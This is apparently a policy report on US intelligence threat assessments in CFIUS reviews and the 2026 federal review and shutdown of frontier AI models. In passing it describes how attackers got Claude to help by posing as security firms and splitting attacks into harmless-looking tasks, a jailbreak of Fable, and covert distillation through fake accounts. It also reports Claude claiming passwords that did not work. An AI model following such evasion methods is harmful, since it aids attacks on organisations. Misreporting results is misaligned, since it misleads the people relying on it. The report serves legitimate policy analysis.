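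An audit could answer the question directly. The closest public example appears to be from the Defense Department, whose inspector general examined in June 2014 how officials determined threat information and passed it to CFIUS, according to Inside Defense. The examination predated the 2018 law and covered only one department. The intelligence community's inspector general summarises its inspections every six months, but ODNI's *Semiannual Report* page identifies these summaries only by date.

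### Cuts at ODNI and the National Security Council

ODNI has since shrunk. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then its Director, began a reorganisation called "ODNI 2.0". A critic in The Cipher Brief saw some value in the plan but objected to cuts to the teams that combine intelligence on cyber threats and foreign influence operations.

More cuts followed in the summer of 2026 under Bill Pulte, an acting Director with no previous national security experience. President Trump had urged him to shrink the office, according to The Straits Times' *US acting spy chief announces new round of staff reductions* (2026). CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) reported that in June Pulte fired six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them. Its source said these people had either outdated tasks or none.

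Later that month the cuts reached the staff who coordinate work between agencies. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function* that ODNI had put a senior official on leave and was believed to have returned more borrowed staff. On July 28, hours before the Senate voted on Jay Clayton, Pulte announced a 30% staff reduction and a fifth, "near final" round of dismissals. Pulte did not disclose how many people the latest round affected, according to DiMolfetta's *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026). By November, Clayton was asking some of the dismissed employees to come back, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

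The loss of coordinators could matter a lot to CFIUS, because the DNI has to gather and combine other agencies' views within 30 days. An analyst who returns to the CIA can still write about a foreign buyer, but someone at ODNI has to request the work, resolve disagreements and deliver the result. There is no public evidence that the cuts reached the people who do this for CFIUS, or that they made any assessment late or less thorough. The latest annual report covers only cases filed in 2025, so it could hardly show the effect of cuts made the following summer.

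CFIUS has documented harm from a different cause, the funding lapses of late 2025 and early 2026, which stopped the clock on active cases for more than 120 days in total and delayed new filings. In his message introducing the report, Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury's assistant secretary for investment security, also mentioned "considerable staffing shortages" at member agencies. He did not say which agencies, or whether they included ODNI.

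The National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy for the President and can observe CFIUS cases, has lost staff too. Just Security's *The Missing Convener* (2026), by the lawyer Eric Johnson, describes how in January 2025 the White House sidelined about 160 officials on loan from other agencies, and that spring dismissed many career officials. The Secretary of State now also serves as National Security Adviser.

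Those departures are documented, but the damage Johnson expects from them is a forecast. He argues that agencies will write conflicting rules, for instance on how much distance an investor must keep from hostile countries to qualify for faster CFIUS reviews. He does not expect the main harm to appear in the review of any single deal, but intelligence could still suffer indirectly. Johnson notes that the NSC coordinated the agencies' contributions, including classified threat assessments, when the Justice Department wrote its 2024 rules on bulk personal data.

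### Nippon Steel's bid for US Steel

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel announced that it would buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. Both the President and the steelworkers' union opposed the deal, although Japan is a close U.S. ally. If politics ever competed with a threat assessment for influence over a decision, it probably did so in this review.

On March 14, 2024, President Joe Biden said publicly that U.S. Steel should remain American-owned. The two companies later complained in their *Petition for Review* (2025) that he had announced his decision before CFIUS began its review. If they are right about the timing, no threat assessment from that review could have shaped his initial position.

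CFIUS told the companies in late summer that it was worried about the supply of steel. Nippon answered with a 100-page letter that promised billions of dollars of investment and proposed a security agreement, according to Reuters' *US fears Nippon bid for US Steel could hit vital steel supplies*. In early September, CFIUS indicated that it was ready to block the deal, then let the companies refile, according to Chou and Sracic's Hudson Institute study of the bid.

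The committee's objection was mainly commercial. USALI's *The Nippon Steel Decision Is Not About Japan* recounts that CFIUS thought a global company's interests would diverge from American ones and that Nippon might eventually reduce US steelmaking capacity. CFIUS raised no significant concern about Nippon being Japanese. The law allows for the concern about capacity, since it lists domestic production for defence among the factors that CFIUS and the President should consider. But intelligence agencies may have had little to add about whether a profit-seeking company would eventually close a Pennsylvania mill.

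The departments could not agree, so the decision went to Biden, who blocked the purchase in January 2025. It was the first time a President had blocked a Japanese investment. S&P Global quoted David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department office that handles CFIUS cases, as saying that public reporting suggested most members wanted to clear the deal. In similar cases CFIUS had accepted a promise to keep supplying American customers, according to Jenner & Block's *Biden Blocks Nippon Steel Deal*.

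Fourteen former officials backed the companies in court with Wilk Auslander's *Brief of Former National Security and Law Enforcement Officials as Amicus Curiae* (2025). They included a former leader of the NSA's CFIUS team, a former ODNI counterintelligence official and Stewart Baker, who had defended the Dubai ports review in 2006. They said they had never seen a President block a deal on such "transparently inadequate grounds". Their experience gives their view some weight, but they relied on the public record and the companies' own filings, and don't appear to have seen the DNI's assessment.

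President Trump ordered a new review in April 2025, and CFIUS sent him its recommendation on May 21. According to a Reuters story cited by TribLive, a White House official said the agencies were again not unanimous, but that most believed conditions could probably address any risks. Trump then let the deal go ahead under a security agreement that gives the US government some rights in U.S. Steel.

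Both presidents accepted that Nippon might take action that threatened national security. They differed on whether conditions could resolve the problem, according to the law firm Cravath. Trump had a legal reason to keep Biden's finding, since CFIUS can impose conditions only to reduce a security risk. Still, Biden prohibited the deal in January and Trump approved it five months later, with the official view of the threat unchanged.

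The intelligence agencies' view of Nippon does not seem to have become public. The reported splits were between the voting departments, and the DNI had no vote. The assessment may have rated the threat from Nippon as low, in which case Biden overrode it, or it may have supported the worry about steel supply. The case shows that a President can commit himself before the analysis exists, but not whether Biden ignored this analysis.

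### Two claims about influence

The law firm Freshfields calls the intelligence agencies' threat analysis "central" to the risk assessment in every CFIUS case. It also described Biden's decision on U.S. Steel as deeply flawed at best and, summarising the companies' argument, at worst a reward for a political ally, the head of the steelworkers' union. The two views are compatible because presidents decide few cases. From 2016 to 2025 they issued decisions on nine of 2,263 notices, or about 0.4%.

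CFIUS cannot stop a deal without a risk analysis, and the DNI's threat assessment is a required part of that analysis. This gives some support to the claim that the assessments change what officials do, but does not prove it. Departments have their own intelligence offices and might have reached the same conclusions without the DNI.

The list of blocked deals also doesn't show whether assessments or politics drove the decisions. Nine of the 11 buyers that presidents have blocked since 1990 had Chinese links. Analysts probably wrote alarming assessments of many of them, but politicians of both parties would probably have been tough on Chinese buyers whatever the analysts wrote. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government never enforced two of the orders, which concerned ByteDance's purchase of the video app Musical.ly and Nippon's purchase of U.S. Steel. Both are among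 the most famous cases on the list, which fits the claim that politics matters most in the largest deals. But there are only two such cases, and outsiders would find political pressure on a small deal much harder to notice.

Some outside experts thought a vote for ODNI would strengthen the committee's focus on security. ODNI officials interviewed for GAO's 2018 report preferred to remain impartial and provide the assessment without a vote, and one said that having a vote could cast doubt on the assessment's objectivity.

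Congress can test the assessments' influence better than outsiders can. Staff of its intelligence committees could use the assessments they receive to check how often CFIUS imposed conditions on buyers that analysts considered dangerous, and how often it cleared their deals without any. They could also look for cases where the assessment arrived after the departments had already decided. Neither committee appears to have published such a comparison.

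## 2023 to 2026: Early AI proposals and reports of misuse

In September 2023, a witness told a Senate subcommittee that the US government might lack the legal power to deal with extreme security risks from advanced AI. A month later, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they were building the largest models, but not to get permission to train or release them. Four senators cited both the testimony and the order in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) that proposed going further.

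### A licence modelled on CFIUS

Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published their framework on April 16, 2024. It would have covered general-purpose models, and models meant for fields such as bioengineering and cybersecurity, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer would notify the government before training such a model, protect it from theft, and get a licence before releasing it. Officials could consider only whether the model had enough safeguards against helping people make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They could license a low-risk model for anyone to download and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

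The senators did not settle who should run the system, but suggested the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency or a new interagency body modelled on CFIUS. The CFIUS model was attractive because it could draw on specialists from several departments and coordinate their work. The senators cited the intelligence community's warnings about AI, but their framework adopted only CFIUS's committee structure and mentioned neither the DNI nor a threat assessment.

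In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the framework but asked the senators to cover AI systems that people cannot control. A threat assessment would not have covered this danger. Such a system could cause a catastrophe even if nobody intended harm, so intelligence about hostile states and criminals would be little help.

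By December the senators, joined by Maggie Hassan, had chosen the Commerce Department. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office there under a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary. A developer would run a test the office designed and submit the results. The Under Secretary could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit the model's release if the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

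In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Senator Maggie Hassan's office called these evaluations "similar to CFIUS" and promised a presumption of approval. The comparison is fair insofar as the bill bars the release only of models that the Under Secretary has prohibited, much as a foreign investor can usually go ahead unless the government objects. This restriction is weaker than the licence in the April framework. Unlike at CFIUS, however, no other department could hold up a release, because a single official would make the decision, with an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

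The bill gave intelligence agencies a small role. The NSA was one of eight agencies that had to coordinate with the office and lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill did not name the DNI or require anyone to assess who might steal or misuse a model. The Under Secretary would compare the developer's test results with a standard scoring guide.

Even that process needed some knowledge of real adversaries. The office had to estimate a "baseline risk", meaning how well a person could create one of these threats without a frontier model. Researchers can estimate part of this by giving volunteers a task with and without AI. But the baseline also depends on the skills and materials hostile groups already have, which intelligence agencies are better placed to know.

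The senators introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote.

### Keeping the regulator out of the intelligence agencies

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, has proposed a much stricter system. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn the government's AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, into an independent agency. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the senators' threshold. Commissioners from both parties would run the agency, and fees from the companies could pay for it.

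ControlAI mentions a CFIUS-like body only in a footnote, as one of several alternatives that Congress "might feasibly choose", and does not argue for it. In the same footnote, it firmly recommends against putting the regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence community. It argues that legal rules about "US persons", which protect American citizens and companies from their own intelligence agencies, would make it hard for such a regulator to deal with American AI developers.

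This is a good reason to keep the regulator separate and have the DNI send it analysis, as the DNI does for CFIUS. Analysts would still face legal limits on what they could write about an American developer, but the regulator's routine work, such as reading test results and questioning engineers, would not be an intelligence activity.

ControlAI also wanted the agency to do its own threat assessments, which it could share with the intelligence agencies. A board with power to shut down dangerous models would ask the intelligence agencies for their views, but they would have no duty to give it a written analysis of each case.

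### What two presidents asked of the DNI

Biden assigned the intelligence agencies work on AI security in October 2024, two months before the senators introduced their bill. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as Memorandum 25, stated that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI advances for their own security. It noted that such states had used research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking to get American science.

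ODNI had two main tasks in protecting American AI. Within 90 days, it and the National Security Council staff had to review the government's intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies spot foreign threats to AI developers and chipmakers. Within 180 days, ODNI had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. The first deadline fell on January 22, 2025, two days after Biden left office. Neither the review nor the list appears to be public.

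Both tasks called for standing assessments, which resemble the NRC's general descriptions of attackers more than the DNI's reports on individual buyers. Biden relied on testing to assess individual models. The AI Safety Institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release, the NSA would develop classified tests of cyber abilities, and the Energy Department would use facilities that could handle classified threat information to test for nuclear risks. The Department of Homeland Security would supply threat information to help plan chemical and biological tests. Intelligence could thus influence what the testers looked for, but nobody had to report who was likely to misuse a model after its release.

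The memorandum also directed CFIUS to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to AI training methods or to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The DNI's usual threat assessment could therefore cover model theft if the likely thief was an investor. It would not cover theft by hackers, dishonest employees or customers, because they do not need CFIUS's approval.

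President Donald Trump rescinded Memorandum 25 on June 5, 2026. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly meant to speed up AI adoption by the military and intelligence agencies. It also directs the DNI to prioritise intelligence on foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes that three days before he rescinded the memorandum, Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models.

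The memorandum also directs the DNI, the NSA and two departments to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days to help protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff, but the memorandum requires neither. It separately directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as sharing threat intelligence. The White House evidently expected that the government might still need information from companies whose contracts it was supposed to end.

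### What developers have seen

The most detailed public evidence of how hostile groups use frontier models comes from the companies that run them. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

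Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. They persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

If a regulator tested a model by making dangerous requests one at a time, the model might refuse them all and still be useful to a group that worked as this one did. During the campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down.

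Anthropic did not publish the evidence that led it to attribute the campaign to the Chinese state. That matters if officials are to rely on the attribution, which intelligence agencies may be able to confirm or correct. Anthropic told the authorities about the campaign and acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a longer account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), of operations it had disrupted since December 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

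One of the most serious was an espionage operation that Anthropic linked to Russia. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked or planned to attack, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They included ministries, embassies and defence companies. The group used AI to check whether security products could detect its malicious software and to rebuild it until they could not. This time Anthropic explained its attribution, saying that one operator spoke Russian, the targets and methods fitted Russian state espionage, and public reporting had connected the same actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group.

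Anthropic warned that such attributions are getting harder because an attacker's skill is no longer a reliable clue to their identity. In another case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, using AI for nearly all the work. A separate Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 similarly found that the most dangerous users stood out for how they organised AI tools rather than for their technical skill. If a gang's attack can look like a state's, evidence from outside the attack, such as an intercepted order or a payment from a ministry, becomes more valuable.

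Intent was even harder to judge in biology. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversary states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. The company concluded that researchers tied to these states were regularly evading its access controls, and that it could not reliably tell users' intent from highly technical requests. It did not conclude that Claude was about to cause a biological attack.

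These cases are a poor guide to how common misuse is, since Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. A developer that searches harder will also find more misuse, so a licensing office that simply counted reported cases could mistake the most vigilant company for the most dangerous.

The cases also involved older or less capable models. Apart from one attempt at copying, Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Fable has stronger cyber safeguards than earlier models, and the general public cannot use Mythos, so the lack of known cases does not mean attackers are uninterested in them. An office reviewing a new model would know how people had abused its predecessors and would have to judge how much of that abuse would carry over to the new model.

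### Copying and theft

A foreign company can benefit from an American model without breaking into the developer's computers, by training its own model on the American model's answers. This is called distillation. It is normal when the model's owner agrees, but Anthropic found seven Chinese AI developers doing it covertly in the months after February 2026. They typically reached Claude through resellers that used false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic published these counts for five of them.

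| Company | Period measured in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the totals can mislead. DeepSeek averaged more than 860,000 exchanges a day, over three times Moonshot's average.

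Copying is a problem for any licence that depends on a model's safeguards, because the safeguards do not transfer to the copy. Anthropic's experiments suggested that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. A regulator could approve a well-protected American model and then find that an unprotected foreign model had acquired many of its abilities.

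Zhipu's campaign also shows a limit of model testing. Its staff tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection. A regulator could not have learned from testing either company's model that Zhipu wanted those abilities or where it would go next.

Anthropic competes with these companies and has a commercial interest in treating copying as a security threat. Its evidence for the copying is detailed, but what the Chinese government wants from the copying is less clear. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, testified at an April 2026 House hearing, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", that Chinese policymakers mainly wanted AI to strengthen a wide range of industries. If so, much of the copying may be commercial. A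 military could still use the resulting models, and intelligence analysts would need to find out whether it plans to.

Stealing the weights would be worse than distillation, since the thief would get the model itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that preventing such theft by a determined state may be impossible without government help. The distillation campaigns show that several companies wanted American models' abilities enough to use thousands of fake accounts to get them, but not that anyone has stolen weights.

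### What the intelligence agencies have published

ODNI released its latest annual unclassified assessment of worldwide threats on March 18, 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). In about a page on AI, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged that China was the most capable competitor and aimed to replace the United States as the world leader by 2030. The agencies wrote that militaries had already used AI to help choose targets, and that it could help design weapons and influence cyber operations. They also wrote that humans must keep control of the machines.

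The cyber section calls China the most active and persistent threat to American networks and warns that ransomware groups are attacking faster and more often. But neither section mentions the theft of American models or their use by hostile groups, although Anthropic had published its account of the Chinese campaign four months earlier. A licensing official who read only these pages could identify the countries of concern but would learn almost nothing about how they use frontier models.

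Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) also pointed out that the assessment left out disinformation. The National Interest (2026) praised its overall analysis of cyber threats but thought it hedged on specific ongoing operations. The agencies may well have described those operations in classified reports, since they have good reason not to publish what they know about an active hacking group. The published assessment therefore gives little idea of how much a classified one could add.

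### Who knows what

Developers and intelligence agencies hold different evidence of AI misuse. The agencies' column below is partly inference because the agencies publish so little on the subject.

| Question | Developer | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| What are people asking the model to do? | Can see this on its own service, if it keeps the records | Often depend on the developer, unless they are already watching the user |
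| Who is behind an account? | Has payment details, network addresses and the requests themselves | May recognise the group or its sponsor from earlier operations |
| What does the user intend? | Has to infer it from the requests | May have intercepted messages or informants |
| What is the group doing elsewhere? | Sees little of what happens on rival services or on models people run themselves | May see some of it |

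A network of fake dating apps shows how little of a misuse operation one developer may see. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities, which talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks. It used other companies' models to suggest replies for its human workers and to make pictures. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Anthropic had to reconstruct the operation and tell the other developers about their models' role in it.

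AI developers sometimes learn things that an intelligence agency would want to know. DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. As a result, Anthropic saw login details for a Russian government database and surveillance footage being analysed by a user probably linked to the Chinese military. Anthropic argues that AI companies will keep seeing real threats that governments don't see.

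The agencies can also recognise threats that AI developers might miss. The annual assessment describes North Korean IT workers who use false credentials to get jobs at unsuspecting companies. A developer might see only a well-qualified applicant, while an agency familiar with the scheme could recognise the false identity. The applicant might never type a suspicious request into a model, so the developer's misuse monitoring would not detect the threat.

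AI developers and government agencies already share some information. Anthropic shares findings with the authorities when it thinks this is appropriate, and the June 2026 memorandum encourages agencies to share threat intelligence with willing companies. These exchanges can help a developer ban an account or catch a spy. But neither Anthropic's practice nor the memorandum requires anyone to combine developers' findings with agencies' intelligence before a developer releases a new model.

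## 2026: The United States begins reviewing frontier models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks on its own. Anthropic thought it too dangerous to release to the general public. Through a programme called Glasswing, it first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could fix their own software before hackers found the same flaws. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic coordinated with national security agencies and consulted them about adding about 40 more US software companies.

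### The list of trusted users

Foreign governments and companies soon wanted Mythos too. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. According to a Washington Post story that Herrera and Nolan cite, Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecom firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecom company's access when the government asked. Other news reports suggested that the company was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

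This dispute was the event of 2026 that most resembled a CFIUS case. A named foreign organisation wanted something sensitive, and the decision depended on who might be behind that organisation. The DNI's analysts answer that kind of question about foreign buyers. But no public rule required a written assessment here or specified whether Anthropic needed permission to add a name.

The Post reported that the longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. It also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic's next release, in June. An intelligence agency was therefore recommending policy, which the DNI is not allowed to do in a CFIUS case.

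### Which agencies should review models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that succeeded the AI Safety Institute, already tested models for developers that volunteered. Anthropic and OpenAI had taken part since 2024, and many other leading developers joined in May 2026. That month, the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, argued for keeping the testing voluntary because it worried that officials with coercive power could hold up models to extract political concessions.

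Other officials wanted the traditional national security agencies to be in charge, and they largely won. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the executive order Trump signed on June 2 divided testing among several security organisations instead of giving CAISI the central role. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The security agencies probably know more than CAISI about how foreign hackers work, but they are much less likely to publish what they find.

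### Executive Order 14409

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a system for reviewing models. The Defense Department was to act through the Director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cyber defence agency, CISA. The departments had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and the standards institute that houses CAISI.

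The departments' first task was to develop a classified benchmark to measure how good a model is at hacking. A model that passes a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order is slightly unclear about whether the Director of the NSA sets the threshold, applies it to each model or does both. In any case, the Director has the main say over which models are covered, after consulting the other officials.

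The second task was to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would count as a covered frontier model.
- If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
- The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The 30 days run before the release to trusted partners, so officials could have much longer with a model before its public release if the trial with partners is long. The order does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. It gives them no power to delay the release, and it states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

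Section 3 does not name the DNI. The three departments may work with "other agencies, as appropriate", which could include ODNI, and the NSA has plenty of its own intelligence about foreign hackers. But the order does not require anyone to write down who might steal or misuse a model, which CFIUS would call the threat. The benchmark helps measure what CFIUS calls vulnerability and consequence, because it shows what an attacker could do with the model.

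The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the threshold might cover too few models, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Federal computer systems holding sensitive details about many companies' models could also attract thieves.

### What NSPM-11 asks of the DNI

Three days later, Trump signed NSPM-11, which directed the DNI to study foreign AI threats and help form security partnerships with willing developers. The memorandum, published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also directs the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing the DNI's findings with allies. It does not mention sharing those findings with the officials who review American models.

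The partnerships, due by October 3, are meant to guard against threats including "malicious distillation attacks", the covert copying that Anthropic has reported. The partners may share threat intelligence, test models together or work on data centre security. A company that learns from the DNI how a foreign group steals models can improve its defences. The same information would help an official decide whether a new model was safe enough to release, but the DNI has no duty to pass it on for that purpose.

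The two documents therefore have the DNI study adversaries and the NSA measure models, but they don't require anyone to combine the results. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which might add that requirement.

### The shutdown of Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. The government's voluntary framework did not exist yet, but a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials several times and that they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

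Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs CFIUS and was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

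According to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes at 1 p.m. on June 12 to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Hours of talks failed. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required government approval before the company let anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

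Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the letter most likely relied on a 2018 export control law. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers. Intelligence about the customer is central to those letters. The Anthropic letter covered every foreigner, so there was no particular customer to assess.

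### What the government knew

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials offered evidence only in conversation. Anthropic understood that they were worried about the jailbreak, which it said amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company later tested other models on the same flaws, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find them too. In one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

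Anthropic had a stake in this result, but some outsiders agreed that the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Administration officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix it and that the administration had imposed the controls reluctantly.

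Amazon's report gave evidence of a weakness in the model's safeguards, but it did not show that any hostile group was using that weakness or planned to. Amazon has also invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and the other callers are unknown. Officials may have had good reasons to trust them all, but CFIUS gets its main account of a threat from analysts who have no stake in the deal.

The government may also have acted on intelligence about an adversary. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one anonymous source who said the government acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it got access or how the White House found out. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

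If that source is right, Anthropic, much like the wind farm company Ralls, had to guess what it was accused of. It argued about the jailbreak when the more serious concern was who had used the model. It could have checked its records for the suspected group if officials had told it where to look. If the source is wrong, the government took two models away from every user without any public sign that a particular adversary was exploiting them.

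### How the models came back

On June 26, the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but its letter did not mention any change for Fable (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI, which the June order had left in a supporting role, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, found both versions extraordinarily strong.

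The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious use, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help work out standards for later models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that Mythos 5 would go only to approved US organisations. These terms resemble a CFIUS mitigation agreement, but the parties negotiated them after the government had shut the models down, and without a legal process that other developers could study.

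Anthropic also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to show them its threat reports before publication. This gives the government more of the misuse intelligence that only a developer can collect. But it is one company's promise, and it doesn't cover what the government should tell Anthropic in return.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, while Fable was still offline. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand. At the government's request, it at first gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

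Accounts of the government's role in choosing the partners differ slightly. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government had vetted them. If officials did vet the partners, intelligence about them could have mattered, as it did with the Korean telecom firm.

On July 8, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both that report and OpenAI's announcement. Neither quotation identifies the official who made the decision or any threat that justified the wait. OpenAI told the government about the model, but it is unclear whether intelligence agencies told the government anything about who might misuse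 it.

The voluntary framework was supposed to make such decisions more regular. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in October that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. It might give the DNI a formal role, but outsiders cannot check.

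### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the government now decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He thinks the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models.

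Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. An essay in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the "voluntary" testing programme was really an involuntary preapproval system. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and thought that Fable and GPT-5.6 had confirmed it.

The administration says its reviews are voluntary. The June order disclaims licensing and criticises "overly burdensome regulation", and a White House official told Politico that the export controls were a last resort. But an administration official also described something close to a licence, telling Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration so that the government could first check that its own defences were ready.

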